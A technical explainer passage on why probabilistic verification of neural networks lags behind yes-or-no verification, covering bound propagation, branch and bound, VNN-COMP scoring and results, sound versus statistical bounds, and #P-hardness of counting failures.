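# Quantitative verification of neural networks: why bounds on the probability of failure lag behind yes-or-no proofs

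## What a yes-or-no proof says and what a probability bound says

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves across a whole set of inputs, most of which will never be tested. Qualitative verification addresses whether any input in the set makes the network break a stated rule, and the answer is yes or no. Quantitative verification, which many papers call probabilistic verification, addresses how likely the network is to break the rule when inputs are drawn at random from a stated distribution. The answer is a probability or, more often, lower and upper bounds on it.

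Work on probability bounds has moved more slowly than work on yes-or-no proofs. Tools for yes-or-no proofs have had a yearly competition since 2020, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) ranked thirteen of them in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. There are fewer tools for probability bounds, they have no competition, and they can guarantee their bounds only for much smaller problems. Researchers disagree about the reasons for the lag, but most of their explanations concern what exactly a tool must establish to give each kind of answer.

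### Networks and properties

A verifier treats a trained network as a fixed function f that takes a list of numbers, such as pixel brightnesses or distances and speeds, and returns another list, such as a score for each possible label. Most networks in this literature alternate two kinds of layer. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, sums them and adds a constant. A ReLU layer then applies max(0, x) to each result separately, so negative values become zero and positive values pass through unchanged. Each such unit is a neuron, and the number that enters its ReLU is its preactivation. A neuron is active when its preactivation is positive and inactive otherwise. Once we fix which neurons are active, the network is a linear function, so a ReLU network is linear on each of many flat-sided regions (polytopes) that together fill the input space. The number of these regions can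 be enormous, which makes verification hard.

A property consists of a set of inputs and a condition that the network's outputs must meet for those inputs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, in which a network reads five measurements about an approaching aircraft, the intruder, and picks one of five advisories. Under Property 3, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the network's own aircraft. The condition on the intruder becomes an interval for each of the five measurements, and the ban on "clear of conflict" becomes a constraint on the output scores. Researchers most often study local robustness, which requires the network to give the same label to every input within a small distance ε of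 an input it labels correctly.

A much smaller case is enough to show the difference between the two kinds of verification. Let a network have two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and a single neuron:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5)

The property is that f = 0 everywhere on this unit square.

### How a qualitative tool reaches its answer

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the qualitative problem as "for all x in the set X, ψ(f(x))", where ψ is the condition on the output. In practice, verifiers look for a counterexample, an x in X for which ψ fails. If they can show that none exists, the property holds. In the two-input example, the preactivation at the point (1, 1) is 0.5, so f = 0.5 and the answer is "violated". This one counterexample settles the question, and anyone can confirm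 it by running the network once.

Showing that no counterexample exists is harder, because the argument has to cover infinitely many inputs. The main technique is bound propagation: start from the range of each input and push ranges through the network layer by layer, so that the final range encloses every output the network can give. For a linear layer the rule is simple. To get the lowest possible value of a weighted sum, take the low end of every input with a positive weight and the high end of every input with a negative weight; for the highest value, do the reverse. For a ReLU, apply max(0, x) to both ends. In the example:

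- x1 and x2 each lie in [0, 1], so x1 + x2 − 1.5 lies in [−1.5, 0.5].
- After the ReLU, f lies in [0, 0.5].

This would prove the property "f ≤ 0.6" in one pass, but it is inconclusive for "f = 0" because the range contains both permitted and forbidden values.

The range [0, 0.5] happens to be exact, but intervals are usually too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example. Let x1 and x2 lie in [−1, 1], and let y1 = x1 + x2, y2 = x1 − x2 and z = y1 + y2. Then z = 2·x1, which lies in [−2, 2]. Interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2] for both y1 and y2, then adds these ranges as if the two were independent, which gives [−4, 4] for z. But y1 and y2 can't both equal 2, because y1 reaches 2 only when x2 = 1 and y2 reaches 2 only when x2 = −1. This excess width compounds over many layers.

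Better methods keep track of such dependencies by carrying linear expressions in the original inputs instead of plain intervals. CROWN, the best known of them, bounds each ReLU above and below by straight lines. If the preactivation p can range from a negative l to a positive u, then ReLU(p) is at most u(p − l)/(u − l). With l = −1.5 and u = 0.5, this gives f ≤ (x1 + x2)/4 on the unit square. On the example with z, linear bounds recover [−2, 2] exactly.

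When bounds are too loose to settle a property, the tool can use branch and bound, which cuts the problem into parts and bounds each part again. For example, the property z ≤ 2.8 is true, but plain intervals give an upper bound of 4 over the full square, which is too high to prove it. Halving the range of both inputs gives four quarters. On the two where x1 ≤ 0, the upper bound falls to 1, so the tool can discard them. On the other two it is 3, which is still too high. When each of those is cut into four, no small box has an upper bound above 2.5. The tool has then proved the property for every point in the square by bounding thirteen boxes, counting the original square. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, uses the same method with linear bounds. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, report that it can process tens of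 thousands of parts simultaneously on one graphics processor.

Input splitting cuts the input region into smaller boxes. It suits networks with a handful of inputs, but halving the range of every pixel in a 28-by-28 image once would make 2^784 boxes. Neuron splitting instead takes a neuron that could be either active or inactive and treats the two cases separately. One such split is enough for the two-input example. If the neuron is inactive, f = 0 and the property holds. If it is active, f = x1 + x2 − 1.5, a linear function whose maximum is at (1, 1), which is the counterexample. In larger networks, declaring a neuron active may not tighten the final bounds at all because, as *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains, bound propagation handles each neuron separately. α,β-CROWN addresses this by adding the constraint to the calculation with a multiplier, which it tunes to make the bound as tight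 as possible.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it returns as true is true, and as complete if it returns true for every true property. Completeness in this sense is easy to achieve. A program that searches for counterexamples for a minute and returns "true" whenever it finds none is complete, but its "true" doesn't prove the property. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) uses a more demanding definition, under which a complete method produces either a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. Bound propagation alone is sound but incomplete, since it can end in "unknown". Adding branch and bound, with suitable rules for what to split, makes it complete.

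Finite time can still be very long. The yes-or-no problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, and complete tools need exponential time in the worst case, so real runs have a time limit and "unknown" remains a common answer. The competition's scoring reflects how much a wrong answer matters: 10 points for a correct "holds" or "violated", nothing for "unknown", and minus 150 for a mistake. (Soundness here refers to the network as a function on real numbers, and both Szász and colleagues and Cordeiro and colleagues warn that a proof about that function need not carry over to the floating-point program that actually runs.)

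### From a counterexample to a probability

The quantitative question also requires an input distribution. Let x1 and x2 be independent and uniform on [0, 1], so regions of the unit square with equal area are equally likely. The network violates the property wherever x1 + x2 > 1.5. This region is a right triangle with corners (0.5, 1), (1, 0.5) and (1, 1) and two sides of length 0.5. The violation probability is its area, 0.5 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.125, or one input in eight.

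The point (1, 1) settled the yes-or-no question, but it adds nothing to this probability because a single point has no area. The probability depends on the whole boundary between good and bad inputs, so a quantitative tool cannot stop at its first counterexample. With a uniform distribution, the general task amounts to measuring the volume of the bad region, which puts it among the counting problems that complexity theorists call #P ("sharp P").

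The violation probability also depends on the input distribution. For the same network, it would be 0 if inputs were uniform on the left half of the square, where x1 ≤ 0.5, and 0.5 if they were uniform on the top right quarter.

Papers usually state the task with a threshold. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, ask whether

P(f(X) satisfies the property) ≥ η

where X is a random input from the stated distribution and η is the probability that the user requires. In the example the left side is 0.875, so the statement is true for η = 0.85 and false for η = 0.9. A tool does not need the exact probability to decide this. If it has a lower bound L and an upper bound U on the left side, it can answer "true" as soon as L ≥ η and "false" as soon as U < η, and otherwise it has to tighten the bounds. The closer η lies to the true value, the more tightening this takes. At η = 0.875 exactly, bounds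 that close in on the true value without ever reaching it would leave the question open forever.

The qualitative question and the quantitative question with η = 1 can have different answers. For the same network, only the corner (1, 1) breaks the property "f < 0.5", so the property holds with probability 1, but a qualitative verifier would still be right to answer "violated".

The term "quantitative verification" predates its use for neural networks. Kwiatkowska (2007), in *Quantitative Verification*, uses it for computing quantities such as the probability that a battery runs low, or the expected delivery time of a message, in systems that move randomly from state to state. In most of the work covered here, the networks are deterministic, and the randomness is in the input rather than in the system's own steps.

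### What the number adds

Downing and Bultan (2023), in *The Case for Scalable Quantitative Neural Network Analysis*, make the general case for measuring robustness with a number. They measure the share of inputs in a region around a given input that keep the expected label, which is one minus the violation probability under a uniform distribution. If two networks both fail a yes-or-no robustness test on the same region, the test gives no reason to prefer either, even though one may misclassify half the region and the other only a tiny fraction of it.

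Changing 1.5 to 1.99 in the two-input example gives a second network, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.99), which violates the same property at the same point, (1, 1). Its bad region is a triangle with short sides of 0.01, so its violation probability is 0.00005, or one input in 20,000. The first network violates the property 2,500 times as often, but a qualitative verifier returns "violated" for both.

By repeating the test at different radii, qualitative tools can bound how far an input has to move before its label first changes. This distance could be used to grade failing networks, but Downing and Bultan point out that two networks can have nearly the same distance to the first failure and very different shares of failures around the input. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, sketch two classifiers for which the rankings reverse. The one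 whose nearest failure is farther away misclassifies most of the points within the chosen radius, and the other does not.

Downing and Bultan also argue that some systems cannot meet a requirement never to fail. Only a car that does not move can never crash, since other drivers can always create a situation with no way out. People argue over crashes per mile and how that rate compares with a human driver's, rather than asking for zero crashes. Similarly, humans fail to read lane markings in heavy enough rain, so every network would be judged "not completely robust to rain", and the useful question is which network makes fewer mistakes in bad conditions. They extend the point to ChatGPT's invented citations, which everyone already knows occur, and say users need to know how often. They grant that the yes-or-no question is the right one where an outcome must never occur.

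This is a short position paper without experiments, and it does not supply everything needed for cases like the car, where zero failures cannot be guaranteed. A misread lane marking does not necessarily cause a crash, and the share of bad inputs in a region equals the probability of encountering one only if inputs are uniformly distributed over that region. The comparison between two failing networks is better supported because it requires only the definitions and a region that both networks share.

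There is a further reason, which does not depend on failure being unavoidable. Some requirements are about probabilities from the outset. Boetius and colleagues take the example of a network that decides whom to hire, and a fairness rule called demographic parity:

P(yes | applicant is disadvantaged) / P(yes | applicant is advantaged) ≥ γ

with γ = 0.8 as a common choice. No single applicant can be a counterexample to this rule, so a search for counterexamples has nothing to look for. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, a survey devoted almost entirely to qualitative methods, likewise concede that quantitative reasoning can express properties such as fairness better than any qualitative approach.

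### Certain bounds and statistical bounds

Exact violation probabilities are out of reach for most networks, so tools compute bounds, and these come with two quite different guarantees.

A sound bound holds with certainty, given the network and the input distribution. It can be computed with methods developed for yes-or-no proofs. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut the input space into boxes and use CROWN to sort them into safe, unsafe and undecided. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound on the probability that the property holds, and one minus the total probability of the unsafe boxes is an upper bound. For example, the unit square can be cut into four quarters. Three are safe because x1 + x2 never exceeds 1.5 in them, and the top right quarter is undecided. The property therefore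 holds with probability between 0.75 and 1, so the violation probability is at most 0.25. This bound is sound, although it is twice the true value.

A statistical bound comes from random samples. If we draw 1,000 points from the square and run the network on each, around 125 will land in the triangle and count as failures. A standard calculation then gives a range of roughly 0.09 to 0.16 for the violation probability at 99.9% confidence, which is much tighter than the bound from four boxes. However, the confidence level describes the procedure, not any single range. If we repeated the whole experiment many times, about one range in a thousand would miss the true value, and we couldn't tell from the data which ones did.

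Baluta and colleagues build this kind of guarantee into a tool called PROVERO. The user picks a threshold θ, a margin of error and a small probability δ of a wrong answer. If the violation probability is at most θ, the tool returns "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ. If it exceeds θ by more than the margin, the tool returns "no" with probability at least 1 − δ. Between those two ranges, either answer is acceptable. The tool only has to draw independent inputs and run the network on them, so it works regardless of the network's internal structure.

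The word "sound" can mislead because papers use it differently. Baluta and colleagues call their procedure sound because its error rate follows rigorously from the laws of probability. Boetius and colleagues call such methods only "probably sound" and reserve "sound" for bounds that hold with certainty. They consider these bounds preferable in high-risk applications. The second usage is safer because the two guarantees differ most where failures are rare.

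For the network with 1.99 in place of 1.5, a sample of 1,000 points will contain no failures about 95% of the time. A user could then conclude with 99.9% confidence only that the violation probability is below about 0.007. That bound is 140 times the true value and is equally compatible with a network that never fails. Downing and Bultan consider this one of the key drawbacks of sampling, which cannot distinguish no failures from a few unless every input is tested. Symbolic methods, which analyze the network's formula instead of its outputs on a sample, can make that distinction, but Downing and Bultan note that these methods are difficult to scale to networks of realistic size.

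## How large the gap is, and whether missing tools and benchmarks explain it

The main track of the 2026 competition contained 3,373 instances, each made up of a network, a property and a time limit. Ladner and colleagues report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of them correctly, or 94%. The largest network in the track was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties.

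No test of this size exists for violation probabilities. The closest is an experiment by Wang and Tsiotras, who turned eight of the 25 benchmarks from the 2025 competition into probability questions. Their tool, BaB-prob, only had to decide whether each property held with probability at least 0.95. It settled 57% of the instances in the benchmark with the largest networks, which have at most 3.8 million parameters, about 1/36 as many as VGGNet-16. Because BaB-prob estimated probabilities by random sampling, its answers were not certain, but their confidence level was above 99.99% on nearly all problems.

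Parameter counts probably exaggerate the gap, since some of the VGGNet-16 properties allow only one pixel to change, but the gap is large on any reasonable measure. One mundane explanation is that yes-or-no verification has had shared file formats and benchmarks and an annual contest, while work on probabilities has had none of these. If so, the gap should close once people build the same things for probabilities.

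### The contest for yes-or-no proofs

According to the VNN-COMP website, the competition grew out of a 2019 workshop. In January 2026 its organizers taught a half-day session in Singapore on how to propose a benchmark and enter a tool.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical edition. Eight teams submitted tools, one withdrew, and the organizers evaluated the other seven on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it, and the extended track if it gets at least one vote. Every network comes in ONNX, a general file format for trained networks, and every property comes in VNN-LIB, a format for verification problems. Teams choose their tools' settings before the organizers publish the final instances. The organizers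 then run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost, with at most six hours of total running time per benchmark.

Nobody knows the right answer to most instances in advance, so a tool that answers "violated" has to supply a counterexample, and the organizers run the network on that input. If the input breaks the property, the tool gets its points and every tool that answered "holds" loses 150 points. The organizers then rescale the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which gives a benchmark with 12 instances the same weight as one with 1,080.

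This setup makes it easy to find out whether an idea works. A new tool can run on thousands of existing problems, and its developers can see where rivals do better. The number of ranked tools rose from seven in 2025 to thirteen in 2026. Vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, scored 2,278.6 points to α,β-CROWN's 2,344.0. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Vibecheck's success suggests that programming labor is no longer much of an obstacle where good benchmarks exist and the methods are already published. It doesn't show that AI coding tools can supply new techniques, because Vibecheck mostly combines known ones. A developer building a tool to bound the probability of failure in the same way would have far fewer problems to test it on and no ranking to compare it with other tools.

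### What a specification file leaves out

A VNN-LIB file lists the conditions that a counterexample must meet. For the two-input network from the previous section, these would be 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1 and f > 0. A tool returns "sat" (satisfiable) if some point meets all of them, which means that the property fails, and "unsat" if no point does. The conditions can include alternatives, such as "class 3 or class 7 scores higher than the correct class". But the file cannot specify how likely each point of the square is, or the required probability η.

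Benchmark designers have worked around other limits of the VNN-LIB format by building what they needed into the network. One benchmark uses a network that predicts how to run a power grid. Checking its predictions requires sines and cosines, which the older version of VNN-LIB could not express, so the designers added layers that compute them. Someone could also add layers in front of a network to turn uniform noise into a more realistic distribution of inputs, but this wouldn't help because the tool would still only have to establish whether a single bad point exists.

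The format has since had a major revision. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the original lacked a precise syntax, semantics and type system. Daggitt (2025) announced new features in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, including properties that involve several networks at once, several inputs and outputs, and the values in hidden layers. Every benchmark in the 2026 regular track had a version in the new format, and several extended benchmarks existed only in that format. The new features allow richer yes-or-no properties, such as a comparison between two networks, but none of them attaches a distribution to the inputs.

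### How the contest scored answers that were not proofs

Some probabilistic methods have entered the competition anyway. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, mostly uses sound methods, but it also offers conformal prediction, a statistical technique that works from sampled inputs. Its developers include this technique because it copes better with large networks, though they acknowledge that it gives only probabilistic guarantees. SobolBox, written at the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, spreads sample points evenly over the input region, estimates the range of outputs from them, and returns "holds" if that range contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

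Under the rules, a "holds" earns 10 points whether it comes from a proof or from a sample, regardless of the confidence behind it. If a tool's "holds" is right with probability p, and the organizers catch every mistake, the answer earns 10p − 150(1 − p) points on average, which is positive whenever p exceeds 0.9375. A tool can therefore gain points on average by answering "holds" without a proof when the answer has a 95% chance of being right, and it gains more if mistakes go unnoticed.

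In 2025 many mistakes went unnoticed, at least in the main ranking. One benchmark had 200 instances and used two networks that sort small images into 100 classes (the CIFAR-100 dataset). NNV came first with 190 "holds" and no penalty, and α,β-CROWN came second with 100 "holds" and 29 counterexamples. Since 190 and 29 add up to 219, the organizers must have given points both for "holds" and for a counterexample to the same property on at least 19 instances, although the two answers can't both be right.

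Kaulen and colleagues also published an alternative ranking. They had found that the same counterexample can produce slightly different outputs on different hardware, so an input that broke the property on one machine could narrowly satisfy it on another. The alternative ranking allowed a tolerance of one millionth, where the main ranking allowed none. With the tolerance, 19 of NNV's "holds" answers on the CIFAR-100 benchmark counted as wrong. Its total there fell from 1,900 points to −1,140, its benchmark score from 100 to 0, and its overall position from fifth to sixth.

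The alternative scoring concerns rounding errors, and it revealed the statistical answers only as a side effect. Kaulen and colleagues do not report which method NNV used on which benchmark, but these 190 answers probably came from conformal prediction, given the size of the networks and the number of refuted answers.

SobolBox has the same problem on a larger scale. On a sentence-classification benchmark, α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 instances, with 433 proofs and 647 counterexamples. The main ranking credited SobolBox with 795 "holds" answers, at least 362 of which contradict α,β-CROWN's counterexamples. The tolerance raised SobolBox's penalties on this benchmark from 21 to 403 and lowered its total from 6,950 points to −54,170.

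These errors are weak evidence of how well the methods estimate probabilities. For a network that fails as rarely as the one with 1.99 in the previous section, it would be true to state with high confidence that the property holds for most inputs, but false to answer "holds". The contest cannot reward the true statement.

The 2026 edition tightened the rules without changing this. A counterexample now has to satisfy the input conditions exactly. If the network's output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but its rivals keep theirs too. NNV again included conformal prediction among its methods, as did its Python successor, n2v. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, NNV returned 93 "holds" answers this time, and no rival refuted any of them. SobolBox returned no "holds" answers on the sentence benchmark.

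Ladner and colleagues' ideas for future editions include stricter soundness tests, a batch-processing mode and, in the longer term, a requirement that tools supply a checkable proof with every "holds" answer. They don't include a track for probabilities, and a proof requirement would probably rule out conformal answers.

A quantitative track would also need a new way to settle disagreements between tools. The yes-or-no contest is easy to referee partly because a counterexample is easy to check, but no single input can show which of two conflicting probability bounds is wrong. If one tool reported that the violation probability was below 0.01 and another that it was above 0.02, the organizers could settle it by counting the failures among 100,000 random inputs. But sound bounds matter most for rare failures, which take far more samples to check. To tell a probability of one in a billion from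 two in a billion, the organizers would need many billions of runs for a single instance.

### When each advance reached each branch

If infrastructure drove progress, the major advances should have followed it. The dates fit this only in part.

| Advance | Yes-or-no proofs | Probability bounds | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bound propagation | 2018 | 2019 | 1 year |
| Hardness theorem for ReLU networks | 2017 | 2023 | 6 years |
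| Neuron splitting | 2018–2020 | 2025 | 5 to 7 years |
| Branch and bound run in parallel on graphics processors | 2020 | 2024 | 4 years |
| Yearly competition | 2020 | none | – |
| Shared file format in the competition | 2021 | none | – |

The dates for parallel branch and bound are for the first preprints, and both final versions came out a year later. Neuron splitting has a range of dates because Bunel and colleagues described branch and bound for these networks in 2018 and in 2020 published the rule for choosing neurons that BaB-prob adapts.

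On the yes-or-no side, the hardness theorem, linear bound propagation and the first work on neuron splitting all came before the first competition, so the competition can't have caused them. Researchers already shared some problems by then, such as the ACAS Xu aircraft networks from 2017, so shared benchmarks may have helped. The competition could plausibly have caused the later progress, when teams turned these ideas into fast, general tools. In both 2025 and 2026, its organizers observed that the best tools all combined linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound.

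The delay for linear bound propagation was only one year, which is harder to reconcile with a general shortage of effort. CROWN appeared in 2018, and a method called PROVEN used the same kind of linear bounds to bound probabilities in 2019. Three of CROWN's five authors also worked on PROVEN, so people who understood the technique could evidently adapt it to probabilities quickly when they wanted to.

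Yet PROVEN had no successor comparable to α,β-CROWN for years. CROWN's developers and others added tunable slopes, neuron splits and further constraints to CROWN, and by 2021 it was the core of a complete verifier. PROVEN makes only one pass through the network, so it often ends without an answer, but Wang and Tsiotras still described it in 2025 as the most scalable analytical method for probabilities. The infrastructure explanation is strongest here, because the two branches had the same starting point and nearly all the later tools came from the one that had a contest.

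### Unpublished code and improvised comparisons

Part of the reason may be that other researchers could not easily build on PROVEN. Its code is not public, so Wang and Tsiotras had to write their own version to compare it with BaB-prob. If a re-implementation is slower or weaker than the original, readers cannot tell. A competition avoids this problem because each team submits and tunes its own tool.

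Wang and Tsiotras also had to improvise a way to check correctness. They counted an answer from PROVEN as a success only if it matched an answer from BaB-prob or from PV, the tool by Boetius and colleagues that splits the input region into boxes. BaB-prob, the method they were proposing, was therefore used to judge one of its competitors. This probably didn't distort the results much, because they checked BaB-prob and PV against known answers on two toy networks and report no case in which PROVEN succeeded while the others all failed. Yes-or-no verification, by contrast, has benchmarks designed to check whether tools answer correctly. One encodes logic puzzles with known solutions as networks, so a wrong answer reveals a bug.

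A fourth method, based on semidefinite programming (a type of convex optimization), ran out of memory or time, and Wang and Tsiotras left it out of their main results, which compare only the other three.

Comparisons between the two branches are even rougher, so small differences in their success rates mean very little. Wang and Tsiotras used a desktop computer with a high-end gaming graphics card and gave each instance 120 seconds. The competition used rented servers with a different card and limited CIFAR-100 instances to 100 seconds.

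### What happened when someone built the tools

BaB-prob is the best available test of whether a lack of effort explains the gap, because it adopts the main technique from yes-or-no verification that probability tools still lacked. Wang and Tsiotras published it in September 2025, two months after the organizers presented that year's competition results, and used the competition's networks. To convert the existing benchmarks, they only had to add random noise to the inputs and pick a threshold, so the lack of dedicated benchmarks was evidently not a serious barrier.

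On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, BaB-prob settled 57% of the instances, compared with 7% for PV. Such a large gain from one paper suggests that nobody had seriously tried neuron splitting for probabilities before, and that neglect explains at least some of the lag behind yes-or-no proofs.

The 57% makes the probability tools look closer to the yes-or-no tools than they are. In the same year, α,β-CROWN settled 64.5% of the yes-or-no instances for these networks, but that benchmark excluded every image that plain CROWN could verify, to make the problems harder. PROVEN, a 2019 method that does little more than a single CROWN-style pass, still settled 49% of the probability versions in an average of 0.17 seconds. About half of the probability questions were therefore easy, and BaB-prob's contribution on this benchmark was the eight percentage points beyond that.

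BaB-prob also succeeds less often on larger networks. When Wang and Tsiotras tested it on convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, a simpler image dataset, its success rate fell from 100% on the smallest network to 33% on the largest. The yes-or-no tool α,β-CROWN also left about 5% of problems undecided after 1,000 seconds each when Kaulen ran it on 60,000 robustness problems for networks trained to be verifiable. But Kaulen was trying to prove that no input in the region fails, whereas BaB-prob's threshold allowed one input in twenty to fail.

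The most telling limit is the use of sampling. After splitting a neuron, BaB-prob describes each part of the problem with linear bounds, as α,β-CROWN does. Once the bounds show that a part contains no violation, a yes-or-no tool can discard it, but a probability tool must also compute how likely an input is to fall in it. That requires integrating the input distribution over a many-sided region. With hundreds or thousands of input dimensions, doing this exactly takes too long, so Wang and Tsiotras estimate the probability from random samples. Their soundness proof assumes exact probabilities, which the program they tested does not compute.

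Missing tools can explain why it took at least five years for neuron splitting to be applied to probability bounds, but they don't explain this remaining obstacle well. Yes-or-no proofs don't require measuring these regions, so the tools for them have no method to borrow.

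## The view that counting failures is harder than finding one

Several papers explain the lag with complexity theory. Finding one input that breaks a property is NP-complete, while counting all such inputs is #P-hard, and theorists have strong reasons to believe #P problems are much harder. If they are right about the cause, probability tools would trail yes-or-no tools no matter how many benchmarks and programmers the field had. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) gave this view its formal basis for ordinary networks in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*.

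### Finding one failure

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. In neural network verification, "yes" means that a violation exists. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. Nobody knows a fast method for any NP-complete problem, and most theorists think none exists.

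Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that yes-or-no verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their proof had flaws, which *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repaired. One flaw concerned the short proof that a bad input exists. A list of the active neurons can serve as this proof because it makes the network linear, so linear programming can quickly find a bad input that fits the list or show that there is none. Using the bad input itself would require guessing real numbers, which *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) points out is workable only if something limits how many digits they need.

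*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains that the yes-or-no question is a linear program if the network has no ReLUs. The question is therefore hard because there are 2^n ways to choose which of n neurons are active.

### How a logic formula becomes a network

The hardness proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which offers three alternatives, and the task is to find true-or-false values for the variables that satisfy every clause. Take this formula with two clauses:

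(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c)

Write true as 1 and false as 0. "Not a" becomes 1 − a, and each clause becomes one neuron:

- y1 = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)
- y2 = 1 − ReLU(1 − (1 − a) − (1 − b) − c)

If at least one alternative in a clause is true, the number inside the ReLU is zero or negative, so y = 1. If all three are false, the number is 1, so y = 0. The network's output is f = y1 + y2, which reaches 2 only when both clauses are true. If the property is "f < 2", an input of zeros and ones breaks the property exactly when that input satisfies the formula. A verifier that could always find violations quickly could therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

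Marzari and colleagues observed that this translation also preserves the number of solutions. Of the eight ways to set a, b and c, all except (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) satisfy the formula, and the same six inputs violate the property. Counting the solutions of 3-SAT formulas is #P-complete, so counting violations is at least as hard as any problem in #P. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, had already proved the same for binarized networks, whose weights and neuron outputs take only two values.

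The proof by Marzari and colleagues assumes that every input is 0 or 1. The match fails without that assumption, because the network above also outputs 2 at a = b = c = 0.5, a point that corresponds to no assignment. More generally, a continuous region that contains any violations usually contains infinitely many. In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) therefore treat the "count" as the share of the input region that violates the property. The 2023 paper calls the problem #P-complete, meaning it is #P-hard and also belongs to #P. In his 2026 doctoral thesis, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, Marzari claims only that it is #P-hard, which is enough for the argument.

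A small addition to the network extends the result to continuous inputs. Pass each input x through a steep ramp before it reaches the clauses:

ReLU(k(x − 0.5) + 0.5) − ReLU(k(x − 0.5) − 0.5)

For large k, this is 0 for nearly every x below 0.5 and 1 for nearly every x above it. If a, b and c are uniform on [0, 1], each of the eight assignments corresponds to about an eighth of the cube, and the violation probability is close to 6/8. Multiplying that probability by 8 and rounding gives the number of solutions. The same method works for n variables if the probability is accurate to within about half of 2^−n. For 100 variables, the error must be below one part in 10^30, which is more precise than any safety case requires.

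### Why exact counting is harder still

Theorists use the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes that starts with NP, to describe how much harder #P is than NP. At the first level, the task is to decide whether some object exists, such as a bad input. At the second, it is to decide whether some object passes a test for every choice of a second object, such as an image that keeps its label under every small change. Each further level adds another alternation of "some" and "every".

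Seinosuke Toda proved in 1989 that a program that could get exact counts instantly could quickly solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. So if a modest number of calls to an NP solver could compute exact counts, the whole hierarchy would collapse to its lowest levels, which most theorists consider very unlikely. Even a perfect yes-or-no verifier would therefore probably not make exact violation probabilities easy to compute.

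The contrast already appears in a network with one neuron. Extend the two-input example to n inputs with positive weights:

f(x) = ReLU(w1·x1 + … + wn·xn − b)

The property is again that f = 0 on the unit cube. To answer the yes-or-no question, add up the weights and check whether the sum exceeds b. To find the violation probability, we have to measure the part of the cube on the wrong side of a flat cut. This part is a polytope, and Martin Dyer and Alan Frieze proved in 1988 that computing its volume exactly is #P-hard. There is a formula for the volume on the safe side:

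P(f = 0) = (1 / (n!·w1·…·wn)) · Σ (−1)^|v| · max(0, b − w·v)^n

The sum runs over all corners v of the cube, and |v| is the number of ones in v. With two inputs, weights of 1 and b = 1.5, the four corners contribute 2.25, −0.25, −0.25 and 0. Half of their sum is 0.875, which matches the earlier result. But the formula has 2^n terms, far too many to add up when the input is an image.

A deeper network can have exponentially many polytopes to measure. For example, two neurons can compute g(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying g twice gives two peaks, and applying it 20 times gives about a million linear pieces from only 40 neurons. Yes-or-no tools have to cover the same pieces, but one good bound can settle thousands of them at once. An exact counter can also settle pieces this way if they are entirely safe or entirely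 unsafe, but it has to measure all the rest.

### What an approximate answer costs

These theorems concern exact answers, which hardly any application needs. BaB-prob, for instance, only had to decide whether a property held with probability at least 0.95. In the worst case, such a threshold test is as hard as an exact count, because repeating it with different thresholds would give the count. But the hard cases are those where the true probability almost equals the threshold, and users can avoid them by accepting a small margin of error.

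How hard it is to count failures depends heavily on the kind of error the user will accept. The table uses the network ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.99), whose violation probability is 0.00005.

| Required answer | Acceptable values here | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.00005 | #P-hard |
| Within 0.01 of the true value, with high confidence | 0 to 0.01005 | Easy |
| Within a factor of 1.8, with high confidence | 0.000028 to 0.00009 | About the same as the yes-or-no question |
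| Within 0.01 of the true value, with certainty | 0 to 0.01005 | No fast method known, but no proof that none exists |

Random testing can easily estimate the probability of failure to within an additive error of 0.01, and the number of random inputs needed depends on the error and the confidence level, not on the size of the network. But with that much error allowed, 0 is an acceptable estimate for a network that fails on up to 1% of inputs.

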